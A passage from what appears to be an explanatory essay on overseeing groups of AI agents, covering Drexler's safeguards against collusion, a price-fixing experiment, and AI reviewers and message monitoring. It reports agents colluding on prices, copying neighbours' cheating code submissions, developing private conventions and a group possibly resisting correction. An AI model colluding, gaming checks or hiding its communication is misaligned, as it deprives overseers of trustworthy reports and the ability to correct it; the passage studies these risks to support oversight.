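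| Repeated decisions that everyone can see | Single decisions, mostly hidden from the others |

The price-fixing experiment fits this list well because it used a few copies of one model that met repeatedly and could see one another's prices. Its result is therefore no evidence against Drexler's claim that a varied group meeting only once would find it hard to collude. But developers often build teams from copies of one model and let them work together for a long time, and Drexler advises against both practices.

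Large numbers aren't enough to protect a group from cheating. Vaid's networks each had 256 agents, and cheating spread even though a quarter of them always submitted honest code. The honest agents couldn't stop it just by refusing to take part, because an agent could copy a neighbor's cheat without anyone else's help.

The same study partly supports the case for oversight. The AI reviewer caught almost every cheat, although it ran on the same model as the workers, so readable work made misconduct easy to detect. The cheats still did harm because other agents could see the rejected code. Vaid suggests testing whether removing that code from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

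Readable messages are of limited use when there are too many to read. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million, which would take one person about 11 years of full-time work to read at 30 seconds each. The messages would also show only part of what happened, because the agents sent few messages relative to how much they wrote. Other AI systems would have to do most of the monitoring, and Anderson recommends that they run on different models from the agents they monitor, ideally models from another developer.

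Anderson warns that agents' messages may also become harder for people to understand, because training agents to cooperate within a limited number of tokens rewards efficient communication. Hanabi agents developed private conventions even though the game allowed them only a few simple hints.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three parts of oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. Messages between agents should help investigators trace how a mistake or a bad idea spread. They are less useful in an audit before release, when the group may not exist yet. Overseers also need to correct the problems they find, and Anderson cites theoretical work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents may not accept correction even if each agent in it does.

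Drexler's safeguards can also conflict with what makes a team capable. He suggests systems that keep no memory from one problem to the next and know little about what the others are doing. This could work well for answering separate questions, where some systems propose answers and others criticise them. But the agents that formalised Fermat's theorem depended on a shared record, repeated contact and being able to see one another's progress clearly.
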